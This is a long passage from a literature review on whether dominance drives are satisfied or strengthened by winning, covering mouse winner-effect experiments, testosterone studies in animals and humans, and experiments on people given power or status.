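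The loser faces the same winner for three days. After that, the experimenters move him to a different winner's cage every day. Each winner stays in his own cage and meets a new opponent daily that has already learned to lose. This goes on for about three weeks. The experimenters end a fight early if the winner has been attacking hard for three minutes, so that he does not injure the loser.

According to Smagin and colleagues, mice with a long series of wins attack almost any other mouse, including much heavier males, juveniles, females and beaten males that are clearly submitting. They also mount a loser, hold him down and nibble the back of his neck while he lies still. The researchers regard this "aggressive grooming" as a ritual that subdues the other mouse with little effort.

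Some winners stop attacking when the loser submits. Smagin, Galyamina and colleagues (2022), in *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems*, divided winners into two groups. The most aggressive kept attacking whatever the loser did, stopping only for short rests. The others usually stopped, at least until the next day, once the loser froze or adopted a fully submissive posture, as a setpoint model predicts.

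The extreme winners are harder to interpret because their opponents were already submitting. They may have wanted a deeper form of submission, or they may have enjoyed attacking and cared little about how the other mouse responded. Falkner and Lin describe experiments in which researchers activated a small part of the hypothalamus in male mice, which then attacked anesthetized mice and even an inflated glove. Neither target can submit, so an urge to attack can exist without any desire for dominance. The extreme winners may therefore show how aggression changes after many victories, but little about the dominance drive.

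It is also uncertain whether winning made the mice extremely aggressive. The 2022 study included only those that had shown the strongest aggression during the 20 days, so they may have been unusually violent from the start.

#### Did their aggression keep growing?

The most direct test of the ratchet model would compare each mouse's attacks in the first few days with his attacks at the end. The 2015 study does not provide this comparison. It filmed each winner's behavior for scoring during his last encounter, and compared winners with mice that had no such record of fighting. Its results would look the same whether aggression climbed for three weeks or jumped after the first few wins and then stayed level.

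The study tracked brain activity over time by counting cells that contained c-fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. In part of the hippocampus, mice with ten days of wins had more of these cells than controls, but mice with 21 days had fewer than mice with ten. In part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, both groups had fewer than controls. Neither count measures motivation, but neither shows a response that grows with every victory.

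Drug experiments provide better evidence that something changes between the first wins and the twentieth. *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens* (Kudryavtseva, Smagin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the laboratory's earlier results. Haloperidol and SCH-23390, which block dopamine receptors, and naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, made mice less aggressive after two days of fighting but not after 20 days of wins. Kudryavtseva and colleagues compare this loss of effect to the tolerance that people addicted to opioids develop, and argue that prolonged winning produces a state like addiction.

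There are at least two other explanations. The mice received the same doses both times, which might no longer have been enough to suppress their aggression if it had grown stronger. That would support the ratchet model. Attacking could also have become a habit, triggered by the partition coming up and less dependent on reward. Such a habit could persist indefinitely without the mouse wanting dominance more than before. Testing several doses would help show whether the drugs had stopped working altogether or had only become weaker relative to the drive.

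#### Are undefeated mice secure?

Winning every day may make mice of some strains more anxious. Smagin and colleagues tested winners in an elevated maze with two walled arms and two open ones, where anxious mice tend to stay between the walls. In one strain, winners spent 12% of their time in the open arms, compared with 39% for controls. In a second strain, winners spent 3% and controls 17%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a third, winners spent slightly more time in the open arms than controls did.

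Across the three strains, the researchers made 30 such comparisons and found 6 significant differences, all of which they interpret as signs of anxiety. This is more than expected by chance, but patchy support for their conclusion that winning makes mice anxious. They also report that the losers were much more anxious than the winners, and suggest that the daily fights may be stressful for both.

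If the winners were anxious, their behavior might fit Hobbes better than Russell. A mouse that has never lost to its current opponents does not know that the experimenter has arranged for it to keep winning. Every day a stranger appears on the other side of the partition, and the mouse may attack because it feels threatened. An unbeaten animal can therefore still be insecure, and these experiments do not show what it would do if it knew that no one could beat it.

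### Two weeks without a fight

If winning is like a drug, a winner that cannot fight might go through something like withdrawal. Smagin and colleagues took eight mice that had won for 21 days and left the partition in place for the next 14 days, so that each winner could see and smell the defeated male beside him but not attack. The day before the test, the experimenters replaced this neighbor with an unfamiliar defeated male.

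| Behavior in a ten-minute test | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first attack | 113 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Total time spent attacking | 26.9 seconds | 60.3 seconds |
| Average length of an attack | 3.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Number of attacks | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| All hostile behavior | 73 seconds | 99 seconds |

The mice attacked sooner and for more than twice as long. The researchers calculated that the first three changes in the table were statistically significant and the last two were not. The evidence for the first two is borderline, because with eight animals an exact version of the same test gives a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers also classified mice as more aggressive after the break based mainly on a rise of 10 to 15 seconds in attack time. If they used this rule to choose these eight mice, the averages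 would exaggerate the effect.

Kudryavtseva and colleagues found a similar rise in their 2025 study. They used the most aggressive winners, with six mice per group for the genetic analysis. Animals chosen for high scores would normally score lower later, since some would have been unusually aggressive on the day they were scored. The selection therefore doesn't explain the rise, but ordinary winners might react differently.

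Neither comparison included winners that kept fighting during those two weeks, so they cannot establish whether the break caused the change. The mice were two weeks older, and their aggression might have risen as much or more if they had kept winning.

If the break was the cause, this would count against the simplest accumulation model, which predicts a weaker drive after a rest. Supporters of the addiction theory emphasize this result, which would fit withdrawal. It would also fit an ordinary appetite that grows back, or recovery from daily fights that had left the mice tired or bored. Giving the mice a break after only two or three wins could help distinguish appetite from withdrawal. An appetite should rebound even then, whereas withdrawal should require a long history of winning.

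During the two weeks, the mice lost no rank and faced no challenges, and a beaten male lived next door the whole time. If they wanted only secure rank, they had little reason to become more aggressive. It seems more likely that they missed the fighting itself, though the arrival of a stranger the day before the test may have made their position feel less certain.

The genetic results complicate the addiction theory. Kudryavtseva and colleagues looked at the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. After 20 days of wins, 2,629 genes there differed in activity from those of controls, and after the break, 1,111 did. Much of the change had apparently reversed when the mice were more aggressive than ever. The researchers argue that the genes that remain altered cause the aggression. But they assumed this in choosing which genes to count as relevant, so the experiment does not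 test it.

All of this evidence on breaks after about 20 wins comes from one laboratory and its collaborators, using the same procedure. Independent support is weaker, because the ten-day winners in The Transmitter's article were still aggressive after their break but were not shown to have become more aggressive. The rise after a break remains only plausible until another group repeats the experiment with a comparison group of winners that keep fighting.

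### Animals that look for a fight

In most of these experiments, the experimenter provides the opponent. Placing a beaten rival in a mouse's cage shows how the mouse treats it, but not how much the mouse would give up to get an opponent. The ten-minute limit also makes it hard to tell whether the mouse would eventually tire of winning, and a winner that has to wait until the next day for another fight may never reach that point.

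A better measure is how hard an animal will work for a fight. Falkner and Lin note that aggressive mice readily learn to perform a task when the reward is a weaker intruder. *Operant social self-administration in male CD1 mice* (Lee, Venniro and colleagues, 2024) describes a series of such experiments by Sam Golden and his colleagues. Adult male CD1 mice pressed a lever for the chance to attack another male. They also came to prefer places where they had fought.

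The conditions favored finding an appetite for aggression. The mice were older males that had lived in isolation, and their opponents were smaller. The experimenters had first screened the mice and excluded the 20 to 30% that were not aggressive.

A mouse that works for access to another mouse does not necessarily want to beat it. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, male CD1 mice pressed a lever to spend a minute with a cagemate behind a wire mesh, where they could hardly fight. They pressed much more than mice that got only an empty chamber. Mice will therefore work for company, and a study of aggression has to rule out that motive.

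Börchers and colleagues found that rats came to spend more time in the compartment where they had met and beaten lighter rats, and that a dopamine blocker removed this preference. But the rats lived alone, and no comparison group met a companion without a fight. The rats may have liked the compartment partly because it was the only place where they had company.

Living conditions affect aggression as well as the desire for company. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, isolated males attacked other males, whereas males that lived in groups did not. Many of the winners in this literature live alone, and even Kudryavtseva's mice have no physical contact with others outside their daily fights. Some of the aggression attributed to repeated victory may therefore come from isolation, or from isolation and victory together. Researchers can control for isolation alone by using a comparison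 group that lives in the same conditions but does not fight, but this does not show whether victory would have the same effect on an animal with a normal social life.

Individuals also vary widely. In the 2015 study, between 67 and 95% of males fought, depending on the strain. In the 2022 study, only some of the winners stopped when their opponent submitted. This difference resembles the split Redish suggested between most drug-taking animals and an addicted minority.

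A few extremely aggressive mice do not establish that there are two kinds of mice, because the top few would look very different from the rest even if aggressiveness varied smoothly, as height does. To test for two kinds, researchers would need to measure a large, unselected group and see whether the extreme mice formed a separate cluster. They would also need to measure the mice before their first win, because a mouse that was always violent may look identical on day 20 to one that became violent by winning.

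## Hormones after a victory and at a secure rank

In one version of the ratchet model, a victory raises an animal's testosterone, which makes it more eager to compete, which leads to more victories. This could produce a lasting rise in the drive for dominance only if winning reliably raises testosterone, the effect carries over to the next contest, and testosterone strengthens that drive. In people, at least, the evidence for all three conditions is weak.

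### How the body limits testosterone

In males, most testosterone comes from the testes. The hypothalamus sends a hormone to the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, and the pituitary releases a second hormone that makes the testes produce testosterone. Testosterone then suppresses both the hypothalamus and the pituitary. Through this negative feedback, a high level of testosterone in the blood weakens the signals to the testes, and production drops.

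The time of year and social events can raise the level at which the body regulates testosterone, but victories cannot raise testosterone without limit. This need not limit the drive for dominance, because the brain may become more sensitive to the same amount of hormone. *‘Winner effect’ without winning* (Dijkstra, Schaafsma and colleagues, 2012) cites a 2010 study which found that winning territorial disputes increased this sensitivity in brain pathways related to motivation and aggression. The drive could therefore keep growing with each win even if testosterone returned to normal after every fight.

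### The challenge hypothesis

In *The "Challenge Hypothesis"*, Wingfield, Hegner and colleagues (1990) tried to explain why testosterone varies so much among male birds. They distinguished three levels. Level A is the low level outside the breeding season, level B is what a male needs to breed, and level C is the most his body can produce. His testosterone rises towards level C when other males compete with him for territory, rank or mates, and falls once they have settled the contest.

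High testosterone has drawbacks that explain this pattern. It may weaken the immune system and make males worse fathers, so Geniole and Carre (2018) describe brief surges as more useful than a permanently high level.

According to McDonald (2001), a male's testosterone exceeds the breeding baseline only when other males challenge him or when fights are frequent. An unchallenged male should therefore stay at level B while breeding and drop to level A afterwards. He would have no surges, so any aggression that depended on them would disappear. His drive would be dormant, like a satisfied setpoint drive, since the first serious challenger would bring the surges back.

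The sociologist Allan Mazur's biosocial model instead predicts that a dominant animal should have high testosterone even when no rival is challenging it. *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* describes the model as a mutually reinforcing relationship: androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, promote status seeking, and higher status raises androgens.

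Some evidence favors the challenge hypothesis. While birds are establishing their ranks, which takes a few days to a week, winners have more testosterone than losers, but afterwards their levels are often indistinguishable. Aires, Oliveira and colleagues found that familiar neighbors provoked a smaller hormonal response than strangers in a cichlid fish (*Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders*). Evidence from monkeys is mixed. *Testing the Challenge Hypothesis in Stumptail Macaque Males* followed seven adults in a stable group and found that testosterone was unrelated to aggression between males, as the challenge hypothesis predicts, but higher in high- and middle-ranking males, as the biosocial model predicts.

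Goymann, Moore and Oliveira (2019) concluded in *Challenge Hypothesis 2.0* that experiments on birds gave the challenge hypothesis limited support as an account of how androgens respond to social challenges. Much of the other support comes from seasonal changes, and *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge* points out that better food or body condition could also cause those changes. *Examining the Role of Testosterone in Mediating Short-Term Aggressive Responses* reports that testosterone does not rise in some highly territorial birds when an intruder appears. An animal without testosterone surges may therefore still be aggressive.

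### Whether winning raises testosterone in people

*Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2016) combined 60 comparisons of winners and losers, with over 2,500 participants. Winners' testosterone rose by about 8% on average, while losers' hardly changed. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations in studies outside the laboratory, many of which tested athletes, and a statistically insignificant 0.08 in laboratory studies. By the researchers' conversion formula, these differences are roughly 19 and 3.5 percentage points.

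The effect may be larger outside the laboratory because athletes probably care more about a match than students do about a laboratory task. But the winners of a real match may also differ from the losers in fitness, effort or confidence. Experimenters can avoid this problem by rigging the contest, and in rigged contests the difference between winners and losers was only 0.03. The difference was also much larger when researchers took the first sample more than ten minutes before the start than when they took it just before. If the eventual winners' testosterone was already rising as they prepared, winning did not cause all of the measured difference.

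In an earlier meta-analysis, Archer (2006) found the opposite pattern, with a difference of 0.38 in the laboratory and 0.05 in sport. It included only 12 comparisons, but the reversal is a reason not to put much weight on either result.

The 2016 figures also can't show what happens over a run of victories. In one of the studies, the same men competed again on a later day, and Geniole and colleagues left out the second contest partly because the first might have influenced it. That made sense for their purposes, but the ratchet model is about how one contest influences the next.

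### Clear wins, narrow wins and losses

An agent that nobody could defeat would presumably win by wide margins. Wu, Eisenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of clear and narrow outcomes on testosterone levels in social competition*, tested whether the margin of victory affects testosterone. Pairs of men played Tetris for 15 minutes on separate computers. The experimenters made up the opponents' scores, telling clear winners that their opponent had scored 30% of their total and narrow winners that they had won by 11 points. They then compared testosterone in saliva taken before the game and 20 minutes after it.

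The hormone results cover 156 men, who started with about 150 picograms of testosterone per milliliter. On average, this level rose by 2.6 in clear winners, 1.8 in clear losers and 2.3 in narrow losers, and fell by 4.5 in narrow winners. Neither winning nor the margin had a significant overall effect.

Among the half of the men who began with more cortisol, a stress hormone, a narrow win did lower testosterone, by about 9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that someone who barely wins avoids further contests to protect his insecure new rank. Hobbes argued the opposite, that insecurity makes people seek more power. However, the researchers had not predicted that only high-cortisol men would respond, and just 18 of those men had narrow wins, so the drop may be due to chance.

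The clear winners are the better comparison for an unbeatable agent, and their testosterone rose by less than 2%. Changes in testosterone also did not predict how much the men wanted to keep playing.

Losing can apparently raise testosterone too. Oliveira, Uceda and colleagues (2014), in *Testosterone response to competition in males is unrelated to opponent familiarity*, had 19 pairs of men race to connect numbers in order. The experimenters rigged the first eight rounds to end in a draw and the last four to go to one man. The losers' testosterone rose by about a quarter, and the winners' did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the losers still wanted to regain their lost status. If so, testosterone was responding to a gap between actual and desired rank, as in a setpoint model, and an agent that never lost would never have this response.

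The losers happened to have less testosterone than the winners before the contest, and afterwards the two groups were about equal, so some of the losers' rise may just be unusually low readings returning to normal.

### Fights that nobody wins

A male cichlid will fight his own reflection, which matches his every move, so he neither wins nor loses. Oliveira, Carneiro and Canario (2005), in *Behavioural endocrinology*, found that Mozambique tilapia attacked the mirror but showed no significant rise in androgens. They concluded that fighting alone does not trigger the hormonal response, which may depend on some sign of who is stronger.

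Dijkstra and colleagues got the opposite result with another cichlid, *Pundamilia*. After 20 minutes with a mirror, males had higher levels of both measured androgens than males shown a dark sheet of glass. In a separate experiment, males that had fought a mirror won 18 of 25 fights against males that had not. The results might differ because the tilapia researchers measured hormones in urine and Dijkstra and colleagues measured them in blood, or the species may respond differently.

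So in at least one species, neither the hormonal response nor later success requires victory. If the response depends on a hard contest, an agent whose opponents give way immediately might not have it.

### How long the rise lasts

Many of these experiments take a single sample after the contest, so they cannot follow the decline. According to Wingfield (2005), testosterone in wild song sparrows rises within 10 to 30 minutes of a staged intrusion. In *Pundamilia*, androgens seemed lower 30 minutes after the mirror fight than immediately after it, but not significantly. The 2016 meta-analysis found no significant difference between studies that took the last sample within ten minutes of the contest and those that waited longer. The rise can therefore last at least 20 or 30 minutes, but these studies do not show when it ends. The difference that lasts for days in birds may persist only because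 they keep fighting.

Whether testosterone surges build on one another depends on how often the animal wins. Suppose that each win adds one unit of testosterone and that the excess halves every hour. An animal that wins once a day has less than a ten-millionth of the excess left by the next fight. If it wins every half hour, 71% remains each time, and the excess after each win levels off at about 3.4 units. Because the loss grows in proportion to the excess, even an unbroken run of wins leads to a plateau, which negative feedback would probably lower.

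### Secure and insecure rank

High rank may affect an animal differently if others might take it away. For *Decoupling social status and status certainty effects on health in macaques*, Vandeleest, Beisner and colleagues (2016) recorded threats, attacks and submission among 252 rhesus macaques in three outdoor groups. They calculated each monkey's rank and how certain that rank was. If A dominates B and B dominates C, A probably outranks C. The more often the record contradicts such inferences, the less certain the ranks are. They also measured three blood proteins that indicate inflammation.

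Higher-ranking monkeys had more inflammation than lower-ranking ones when ranks were uncertain, and somewhat less when ranks were certain. Moving up a quarter of the hierarchy was associated with a doubling of the protein TNF-α when rank was uncertain and a fall of about 44% when it was certain. C-reactive protein showed this pattern only in males.

The researchers interpret uncertainty about whether others will submit as a major source of stress. But they took blood only once, so poor health might instead have made some monkeys' ranks uncertain. They also did not measure how much any monkey wanted to dominate others. If this stress makes high-ranking animals more aggressive, full security would remove the reason Hobbes gave for escalating.

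### When rank rises and testosterone does not

In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players' status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) studied a Japanese university rugby team in which rank depends strictly on seniority. Players divided 1,000 yen in pairs. One man proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, neither got anything. The researchers measured willingness to yield by subtracting the least a player would accept from the amount he offered. A player who offers 500 yen and would accept 200 scores 300, while one who offers 300 but insists on 400 scores −100.

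Thirty players took part twice, two years apart. By the second round they had become more senior and more demanding, but their baseline testosterone had not changed significantly. Dominant behavior can therefore increase with rank without a lasting rise in testosterone. In the first round, men with more testosterone yielded more than men with less, but in the second they yielded less.

This doesn't show that gaining rank strengthened anyone's drive. By the second round, the players mostly faced men junior to them, from whom they could expect deference. The finding that high-testosterone juniors yield more is also uncertain, because it did not recur among the junior players in the second round, and Inoue and colleagues say it may have been a false positive.

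### From hormone to motive

Removing the testes makes males less aggressive in several species, including chickens and mice. Dijkstra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which drugs that block androgens abolished the winner effect in tilapia. In people, the connection is much weaker. Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, combined three kinds of studies:

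| What researchers related to aggression | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline testosterone | 0.054 | 0.028 to 0.080 |
| Short-term change in testosterone | 0.108 | 0.041 to 0.174 |
| Testosterone given by experimenters | 0.046 | −0.015 to 0.108 |

Only the experiments in the last row can show that testosterone causes aggression, and their combined result was not significant. A correlation of 0.046 would explain about 0.2% of the variation in aggression, and even the top of the interval would explain only 1.2%. There were only about a dozen of these experiments, and their doses and methods varied widely, so testosterone could still have a larger effect in some people or situations.

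Geniole and colleagues describe an experiment in which testosterone made men more aggressive only if they scored high on dominance as a personality trait. In another, it increased women's motivation to compete after a victory, again only in those with high scores. These findings need independent replication in large samples. If they hold up, testosterone may amplify a drive that some people already have.

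Aggression is an imperfect measure of the dominance drive in people, as it is in animals, because a ruler whom everyone obeys has no need to attack anyone. Inoue and colleagues cite an experiment in which men given testosterone punished stingy offers more severely but also rewarded generous ones more. They take this as a sign that testosterone promotes status-seeking by whatever means suits the situation. But generosity tends to win people's admiration more than their submission, so this result may have more to do with prestige than with dominance.

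### What fades after a win

Endocrine decay, the return of hormones to their usual level after a contest, may help explain why some animals are bolder for a short time after a win. It also counts against the idea that testosterone builds up across widely spaced victories. But it is not evidence that learned ambition fades. A manager who learns that shouting gets him his way may have normal hormone levels by the evening, but he will still know the next morning that shouting works. Likewise, in the prediction-error model, the value an agent has learned to place on winning does not decline during a rest.

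To find out whether learned ambition fades, researchers would need to test motivation well after the hormones had settled, for example by seeing whether past winners would give something up for a chance to dominate someone. Researchers cannot tell from hormone measurements alone whether an unchallenged animal has lost interest in dominance or has nobody left to subdue, because on the challenge hypothesis its testosterone would be at baseline in both cases.

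## Experiments and surveys on people who gain power or status

Researchers can study people's desire for power more directly than by measuring hormones. They can ask people how much power they want, let them pay for it, or put some in charge at random and watch what they do. Some of these studies suggest that the desire for power is easily satisfied, and others suggest that having power or status makes people want more. But the studies often measure different desires, and few measure the desire to have others submit.

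### Power as a way to be free

In *Power and Choice* (2011), Inesi and colleagues proposed that people want power over others partly because they want a sense of control, which choice in their own lives can also provide. If so, people who lack either power or choice should want the other more, and getting it should satisfy them. Six experiments supported this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people with plenty of choice do not strive as much for power. The researchers also found that once people had either power or choice, adding the other brought diminishing returns.

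This looks like a setpoint for control in general, not for dominance. The threshold also has limited relevance to rulers, because it concerns giving choice to people who already have power, or power to people who already have choice. A king who conquers a second province is gaining more of the power he already has, and we can't infer from the threshold whether the second province satisfies him less than the first.

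In nine studies published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India, Joris Lammers and others examined whether people want power to influence others or to have autonomy. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

The result for influence could mean that people want influence so much that no amount satisfies them, or that they don't want it much in the first place. Lammers and his colleagues favored the second reading and concluded that people seek power mainly to be masters of their own lives. In their data, people who experienced their power as influence did not want power any more than others did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gaining influence makes people want more power. This was an average result, though, and could have hidden a small minority with a strong desire to command others.

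In *Does Influence Beget Autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers asked whether influence makes people feel free. Each of their 298 participants spent seven minutes describing one of five experiences: controlling others, having no control over others, being free of others' control, being controlled by others, or their last trip to buy groceries. Participants then rated how much influence and autonomy they had at the time. Leach and colleagues combined these ratings with data on 498 people from earlier studies, including two of the nine from 2016.

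People felt no freer on occasions when they had high influence than on occasions when they had low influence (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.77). But they felt much freer, by 1.41 standard deviations, when they had high influence than when somebody else was in control. In a separate survey of 266 students, those who felt influential also tended to feel in control of their own lives, though the link was weaker among those who already felt powerful. So influence may help people escape the control of others but add little to their freedom beyond that.

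This suggests how someone could pursue power for a lifetime without an insatiable drive for it. Suppose a manager wants to be left alone and accepts a promotion to get away from her boss. The new job gives her fifty people to command but no more freedom, so she tries for the next one. To others she would look insatiable, although she still wants the same freedom and has never had it. Someone nobody could control would not have this reason to keep seeking power.

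Asking people to remember a time they had power is a weak way to study power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues argue in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) that remembering power is not the same as having it, and that participants may guess what the experimenters expect. They recommend giving people real power with real money at stake.

### Paying to decide for someone else

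In Gidseg's game, 193 students could buy control over a partner's earnings but not over their own. This experiment is the main evidence against the view that people want power only for the sake of autonomy.

She also tested whether the students who bought power were paying for the outcome or for being the one who decided it. Later in the experiment, she let them choose between $12.30 for each player and the outcome they had paid for earlier, which left them with a little less. Students who had only raised their partner's earnings chose the equal amounts 74 to 80% of the time, and those who had only lowered them did so about 98% of the time. Since these students rarely gave up money for the outcome alone, they seem to have paid largely for the power to decide.

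The students who only lowered their partner's earnings are the closest in this experiment to people with a strong dominance drive, but there were just 20 of them and their behavior was inconsistent. Those who played for money first bought much less power when they could change only worthless points, which suggests that they cared about making their partner poorer, but the students who played for points first showed no such difference.

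Gidseg varied how far each dollar widened the range of outcomes. Except for the quarter of students who hardly ever bought power, participants bought a wider range when it was cheaper. Someone who wanted a small, fixed amount of power would have spent less as the price dropped and ended up with the same amount. The result counts against a low setpoint, but not strongly, because a student who spent one dollar every round regardless of price would also have ended up with more power. It cannot rule out a high setpoint, because even at the lowest price nobody could move a partner's earnings by more than $8.

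### High status, or higher status than other people

Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tried to find out whether people want only to be respected or want to be respected more than the rest of their group. Everyone in a group could be satisfied at once only in the first case.

In their first study, 226 students in groups of five rated one another's status from personality and skill scores. The experimenters then gave each student made-up results, which put the student's own status at either 6 or 4 out of 7 and the average for the rest of the group at either 6 or 4. Students reported higher well-being when their own status was high, and also when other people's was low. They reported no higher well-being when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4.

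In the second study, 715 people online chose between two imaginary groups. In one group, their own status would be 5 and everyone else's would average 6. In the other, everyone else's would average 4, and the researchers varied the participant's own status.

| Own status in the second group | Share who preferred the second group |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
| 4.50 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
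| 3.33 | 27% |

About half the participants would give up nearly a full point of respect to be slightly above average instead of below it. But a quarter preferred the first group even when choosing the second would not have meant less respect, so the wish to outrank others is not universal. In the last two rows of the table, the participant would be below average in either group, so people who chose the second group accepted less respect without getting to outrank anyone.

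A desire to be above others can still have a setpoint. A person might be content with any lead, however small, or might always want a larger one. Anderson and Hildreth did not test which is true, because the largest lead was two points in the first study and one point in the second. Even someone content with a small lead would have a reason to hold other people back, since every gain by a rival would shrink the lead.

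These were also studies of status, meaning respect and voluntary deference. Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) studied the same kind of status in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* and concluded that having it makes people want it more. The selection effect that Russell described for power could produce the same result even if high status had not changed anyone. Randomly assigning people to high or low status solves this problem, but the assigned status is usually fictitious and lasts only a few minutes.

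Even if gaining status strengthens the desire for it, this does not show that each gain makes people want more. Someone who has just learned that others rate them highly has something to lose, and may only want to keep the status they have. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* describes people as monitoring their standing vigilantly and reacting strongly to threats to it. To distinguish a growing desire from the defense of a gain, researchers would need to ask whether people want *more* status than they now have.

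The effect may not be specific to status, either. Guinote (2016) argues that power makes people want and pursue goals more strongly in whatever areas they consider important. If that is right, newly powerful people who love dominating others will do more of it, but those who care more about something else, such as gardening, may put more effort into that.

### Leaders who could lose their position

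Hobbes thought that people seek more power to protect what they have. The best experimental evidence for this comes from *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) and from follow-up experiments described in *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016).

The experimenters told some participants that they would lead a group, evaluate its members and decide their rewards. They assured some of these leaders that the roles were fixed, and told the others that the roles might change depending on how everyone performed. A third set of participants worked as equals. The experimenters then mentioned that one group member was especially good at the task, so this person could help the group but might also outshine the leader.

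In one experiment, leaders assigned roles for building a puzzle. Those who scored high on a dominance questionnaire and could lose their position tended to make the skilled member the timekeeper, a role with almost no influence on the result. In a second experiment, leaders had to send someone away, and the same kind of leader tended to dismiss the skilled member and keep an inept one. In a third, such leaders kept most of the best clues to themselves.

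When their position was secure, dominance-motivated leaders no longer sidelined the skilled member, and they shared clues freely. Leaders who mainly wanted admiration put the group first whether or not they were secure.

Mead and Maner extended this work in *On keeping your enemies close* (2012). Dominance-motivated leaders who could lose their position placed their chair about 5 inches from a skilled subordinate's, while people high in the same motive but equal in rank to their partner left about 25 inches. The more a leader worried about being outperformed, the closer the chairs were. The effect disappeared if the leader's position was secure, if the subordinate posed no threat or if the group faced a rival group. In other experiments, leaders whose position was insecure stopped a talented subordinate from exchanging messages with the others or put that person in a room alone.

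Maner and Case suggest that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power. Their results support an important part of Hobbes's argument, since making these leaders secure stopped the behavior. The results also count somewhat against Russell, because if the leaders had enjoyed subduing people for its own sake, some should have demoted the skilled member even when they had nothing to fear. The average results showed no sign of this.

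But these experiments tested how leaders defend a position, not whether they try to extend it. The secure leaders had no chance to gain more followers or demand greater obedience, so we don't know whether they would have taken it. The questionnaire also measures more than the dominance drive. Someone could agree with "I like to give orders and get things going" because they want to organize people rather than coerce them. Scores on it correlated with the desire for admiration at 0.30 to 0.65, although the researchers adjusted for that overlap. The experiments also come from one group of researchers using very similar methods, so a replication by another group would be useful.

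### Leaders who get more power over pay

Bendahan and colleagues had leaders divide money between themselves and followers, who could do nothing about the leaders' choices. In their first experiment, they picked 162 of 478 business students as leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and either three options or four. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 by taking 60 from the follower. Leaders with four options could also gain 150 by taking 180. Where there were three followers, they shared the same total losses.

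Among leaders with the least power, 39% took one of the selfish options. This rose to 61% with more followers, 59% with the extra option, and 78% with both.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader would do, and only 3% named the selfish option. Everyone learned this result. All leaders began with one follower and three options. For 72 of them, the researchers added two followers after the fifth round and a fourth, very selfish option after the tenth. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage.

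| | Rounds 1 to 5 | Rounds 6 to 10 | Rounds 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders whose power grew | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Many leaders broke a rule they had endorsed. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not take the selfish option, 47% of those with constant power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. Leaders who scored high on honesty were less selfish at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power.

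The second row of the table is the most relevant to the ratchet model. These leaders exercised power 15 times without losing it or meeting resistance, and they became no more selfish. If using power quickly strengthened the desire for it, their behavior should have changed too. Getting *more* power made the difference, and that also changed the terms on offer.

In the second experiment, a leader with one follower gained 50 points by cutting that follower's pay from 70 to 10. A leader with three followers gained the same amount by cutting each one's pay only to 50. Some leaders who were unwilling to take a lot from one person may have been willing to take a little from each of three. The fourth option then tripled the possible gain. A leader could therefore have behaved worse at each stage without any change in greed or conscience.

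Bendahan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that power makes breaking social norms less uncomfortable. Such a loss of restraint would make a person more dangerous without necessarily strengthening any drive. In any case, the reward in this experiment was money. The followers sat passively in the same room or laboratory and never had to obey anyone.

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, looked for a change in the leaders themselves. They told some of their 206 participants that they would be the "Boss" of a group task and others that everyone would have equal control. While waiting, participants filled in a questionnaire that measured, among other things, how entitled they felt to special treatment. Being made Boss had no significant effect on entitlement overall. It seemed to raise entitlement among people with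 high testosterone, but the difference between them and people with low testosterone was not significant (p = 0.091).

Mead and colleagues suggest that power and narcissism may reinforce each other in a vicious cycle. Entitlement could plausibly keep raising what a person wants, since a privilege they come to see as their due will no longer satisfy them. But the experiment tested at most half of this cycle. The participants had not yet commanded anyone, and the researchers did not test whether those who felt more entitled would seek more power.

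### Whether the results conflict

Many of these findings could be true of the same person. She might want less power once she has control over her own life, still care about being more respected than her colleagues, and undermine a talented subordinate only when her job is at risk. The studies seem to disagree about whether the drive fades or grows largely because Inesi and Lammers studied the desire for control over one's own life, while Anderson and his colleagues studied the desire for respect.

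The findings of Lammers and Gidseg conflict more. Lammers and his colleagues found that people want power for autonomy, whereas Gidseg's students paid for power that gave them no autonomy. People may have a mild taste for influence, enough to spend a dollar on but not enough to shape a career. Or Gidseg's students may have been buying choice. They liked having a wide range of options, including ones they did not use, and Inesi and colleagues found that choice can substitute for power. An experimenter could check this by selling participants a wider range of options in something that affects nobody else. If they paid just as much for those options, Gidseg's results would not be evidence of a desire for power over people.

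The results of the experiments on leaders also seem to conflict about security. Maner and Mead's secure leaders behaved well, but many of Bendahan and colleagues' leaders exploited their position, which was completely secure because their followers had no say. This is probably because the second group had to give up money to behave well, while the first group had to give up little. Security removes one reason to mistreat people, but it leaves the other reasons in place and also removes the fear of retaliation.

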